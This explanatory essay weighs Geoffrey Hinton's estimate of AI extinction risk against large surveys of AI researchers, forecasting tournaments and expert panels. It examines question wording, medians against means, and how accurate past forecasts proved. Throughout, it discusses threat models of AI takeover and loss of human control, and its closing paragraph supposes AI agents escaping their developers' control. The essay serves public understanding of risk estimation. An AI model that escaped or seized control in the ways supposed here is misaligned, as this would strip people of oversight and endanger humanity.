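*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed 18,459 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It offered them $50 and described the survey only vaguely, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more likely than others to reply. The 2,778 who answered, 15 percent of those emailed, included Yoshua Bengio, who had given ABC his figure of about 20 percent three months earlier.

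Each respondent asked about extinction randomly received one of three versions of the question. In the version with a deadline, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. Disempowerment includes a takeover that leaves people alive, so this outcome is closer to the one Hinton estimates than extinction alone would be.

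| What would cause the outcome | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. With groups this large, such a gap in the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The wording probably raised their estimates, perhaps because a named cause makes the story easier to imagine. Adding a deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

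Wording mattered far more when the survey asked about dates. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For a similar-sounding question about every occupation, the date was 2116.

For the version with a deadline, the median answer is 5 percent and the mean is 14.4 percent, so a newspaper can truthfully quote either. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70 percent. The median is 5 because the two middle answers are both 5, and the mean is 14.4 because the answers add up to 144. If the most worried researcher changes her answer from 70 to 10, the mean falls to 8.4 but the median stays at 5.

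The middle half of the researchers' answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, which puts the upper quartile at 20 percent or slightly above. Depending on the version of the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. So a researcher who said 10 percent was a little more worried than the typical colleague, and one who said 20 percent was more worried than roughly three-quarters of them. Hinton's range is high for the field but not eccentric. Its midpoint is also very close to the survey mean, so someone who adopted the mean answer would land in his range without giving his opinion any weight.

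*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives only the mean of the researchers' estimates and calls it extinction risk. Its sentence on the mean omits that half the researchers said 5 percent or less, and that some of the outcomes they had in mind would leave people alive. The review does warn that estimates of "doom" use different definitions.

The low response rate is a bigger worry. When Grace summarised the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on a forum, one reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace and her colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found none that would change the results much. Still, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, the true mean would be about 2 percent. That is very unlikely, but the true mean could still lie between 2 percent and the reported figure.

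Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were experts in building AI, but not necessarily in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the danger may help people see it more clearly, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

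The researchers were not good at forecasting their own field either. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow just under three years later, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. One of the researchers behind it was Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had found that political experts forecast poorly in their own fields. The tournament brought together 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, mainly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear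 war, pandemics and other threats.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they compared arguments, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good predictions.

The organisers paid for accuracy, which is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts what the other participants will say and earns more for being right about that. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

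| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Even the bottom of Hinton's range is more than three times the AI experts' figure for extinction by 2100, and about 26 times the superforecasters'. He usually has a shorter period in mind, which widens the gap. The AI experts' 12 percent figure for a catastrophe falls within his range, but it includes disasters that leave most of humanity alive.

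Part of the gap comes from defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. That is a decent argument that at least 5,000 people would survive, but it doesn't apply to a takeover, which Hinton's range also covers, because an AI that already controlled everything important could leave remote villages alone.

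In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had been offered money for their best arguments. Hinton conceded much more than most of these participants when he lowered his estimate from more than 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when the date was too distant for the result to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. This is consistent with that explanation, but also with honest disagreement about what very advanced AI would do, which a question about the next three years barely touches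 on.

The Forecasting Research Institute later chose a smaller group of 22 people because they disagreed, and asked them to find out why. It reports that the worried side gave a 20 percent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The top of Hinton's range would have put him with the worried side, but the 20 percent figure does not represent specialists in general, because the organisers picked these specialists for being concerned.

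### What happened to the tournament's shorter forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

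| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. Faster progress in language models explains all of them, so the true ratio is well below 65 to 1. The results are still a reason to trust the AI experts more than the superforecasters about how quickly AI improves.

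Being right about speed doesn't make the experts right about extinction. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, some participants gave a second estimate that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about what such AI would do, which none of the 38 questions tested.

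Specialists weren't more accurate than superforecasters on every subject, either. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Different people answered the climate questions, but the pattern suggests that specialists may tend to expect dramatic change in their own field, which helped their forecasts on AI but not on hydrogen.

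Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, which did well because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The formula would be useless for forecasting human extinction, because it would give a zero chance every year and look accurate until extinction happened.

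Participants who were most accurate on near-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate, so the organisers could not use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to believe, as they had hoped. Only 38 questions had been resolved, so the comparison could have missed a modest link. For now, neither Hinton nor his critics can claim that better forecasters agree with them.

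### Panels and reports since 2025

The institute's newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters every month. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI develops before 2030:

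| Progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who held these medians and saw a 25 percent chance of rapid progress and a 75 percent chance of slow progress would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4 percent. Hinton expects AI to surpass people soon, so the second row is the fairer comparison with his estimate. Its figure for 2050, the date closest to the 20 or 30 years he usually gives, is half the low end of his range, even though it covers disasters far short of extinction. But Hinton's figure, unlike the experts', would also include a takeover that killed no one.

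The same experts gave a much higher probability, 62 percent, that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A headline saying that experts expect an "AI disaster" could therefore be accurate without referring to the extinction Hinton fears.

Different timelines explain some of the gap between Hinton and the panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it around 2050. This implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, while Hinton said in December 2024 that AI smarter than people had an even chance of arriving within four to 19 years.

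The panel may again be underestimating the speed of AI progress. Its experts forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since the previous summer, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by more.

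Other recent studies covered milder harms or surveyed a less representative group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, about one in 8,000 people worldwide, or a loss of $100 billion. These estimates are similar to Hinton's only because they are for harms much less severe than extinction.

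*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before anyone had spoken, their median was about 50 percent, ten times the median among the researchers in that survey. The adapted wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than those who don't.

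The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts, published the most prominent recent report on 11 October 2026. The report gave no probability of extinction, but it compared 17 threats and named two that could cause human extinction by 2100: famine after a nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the qualification that "the likelihood of both dangers remains low". Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) includes "may" in its headline but leaves out the low likelihood.

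凤凰网 went further, with a headline that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, which the numbers in its article don't support. The commission estimated that malicious use of AI could lead to the loss of 10.4 billion healthy years of life by 2100, compared with 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. These are estimates of total harm and can't show which threat is more likely to kill everyone. The estimate for obesity is about the same as for AI. Extinction would mean losing far more, at least 240 billion healthy years if 8 billion people each lost 30.

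The commission was also worried about people using AI to make biological weapons, a danger Hinton treats separately from AI acting on its own. The word "low" is too vague to confirm or contradict his range.

### Where Hinton stands among the estimates

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% |
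| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die | To 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die | To 2100 | 2% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | About 50% |

Hinton's estimate is higher than the typical estimate in every group here except the Harvard audience, though the panel's figure for rapid progress reaches the bottom of his range. A large minority of the AI researchers gave estimates as high as his or higher, but most experts think the risk is smaller.

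The survey of AI researchers is the best comparison for Hinton's figure, because its question combined extinction with loss of control, but it is three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and promised the results soon in its *FAQ*. The new answers might not be higher. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline, stayed at 5 percent. Those answers are consistent if the researchers think of the danger as a one-time risk that is the same whenever such AI arrives.

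### Whether procedure improves a guess

The best evidence for formal methods comes from the tournament's resolved questions. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters, a large gain. A survey's median should also be harder to distort than an interview answer, since one person's mood or one interviewer's phrasing affects it very little.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, though, and the same would be true among Hinton's acquaintances. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI's progress on all four of the tournament's measures, and they could also share a mistaken assumption about whether people can control a system smarter than they are.

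The sceptical case against surveys is that they turn vague feelings into figures like 0.38 percent, which look like measurements. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The answers fell by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first gave examples of very unlikely events and their odds. Specialists' answers may shift less, but a few examples could not move people so far if they really had a probability in mind.

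Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness, because it rewards knowing what other people believe. Participants who scored best on it gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, and that they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together. They may have scored better because they already knew one another's views.

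Even the people running these studies can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader noticed that it had treated predictions about the panel's future opinion as predictions about AI. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate can still expect 30 percent of a panel to call it rapid, which isn't the same as giving rapid progress a 30 percent chance. The reader could find the error only because the institute had published its exact question, and nobody can check the number Hinton gave on the radio in that way.

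Procedure seems most useful for finding out what would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should shift estimates of AI risk. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 15 percent says she would raise it to 25 if AI agents escaped their developers' control for a month by 2029, and lower it to 10 if they didn't. To be consistent, she must put the chance of an escape at one in three, because a third of 25 plus two-thirds of 10 is 15. If 2029 passes without an escape and she still says 15, she has to explain why she didn't lower her estimate to 10.
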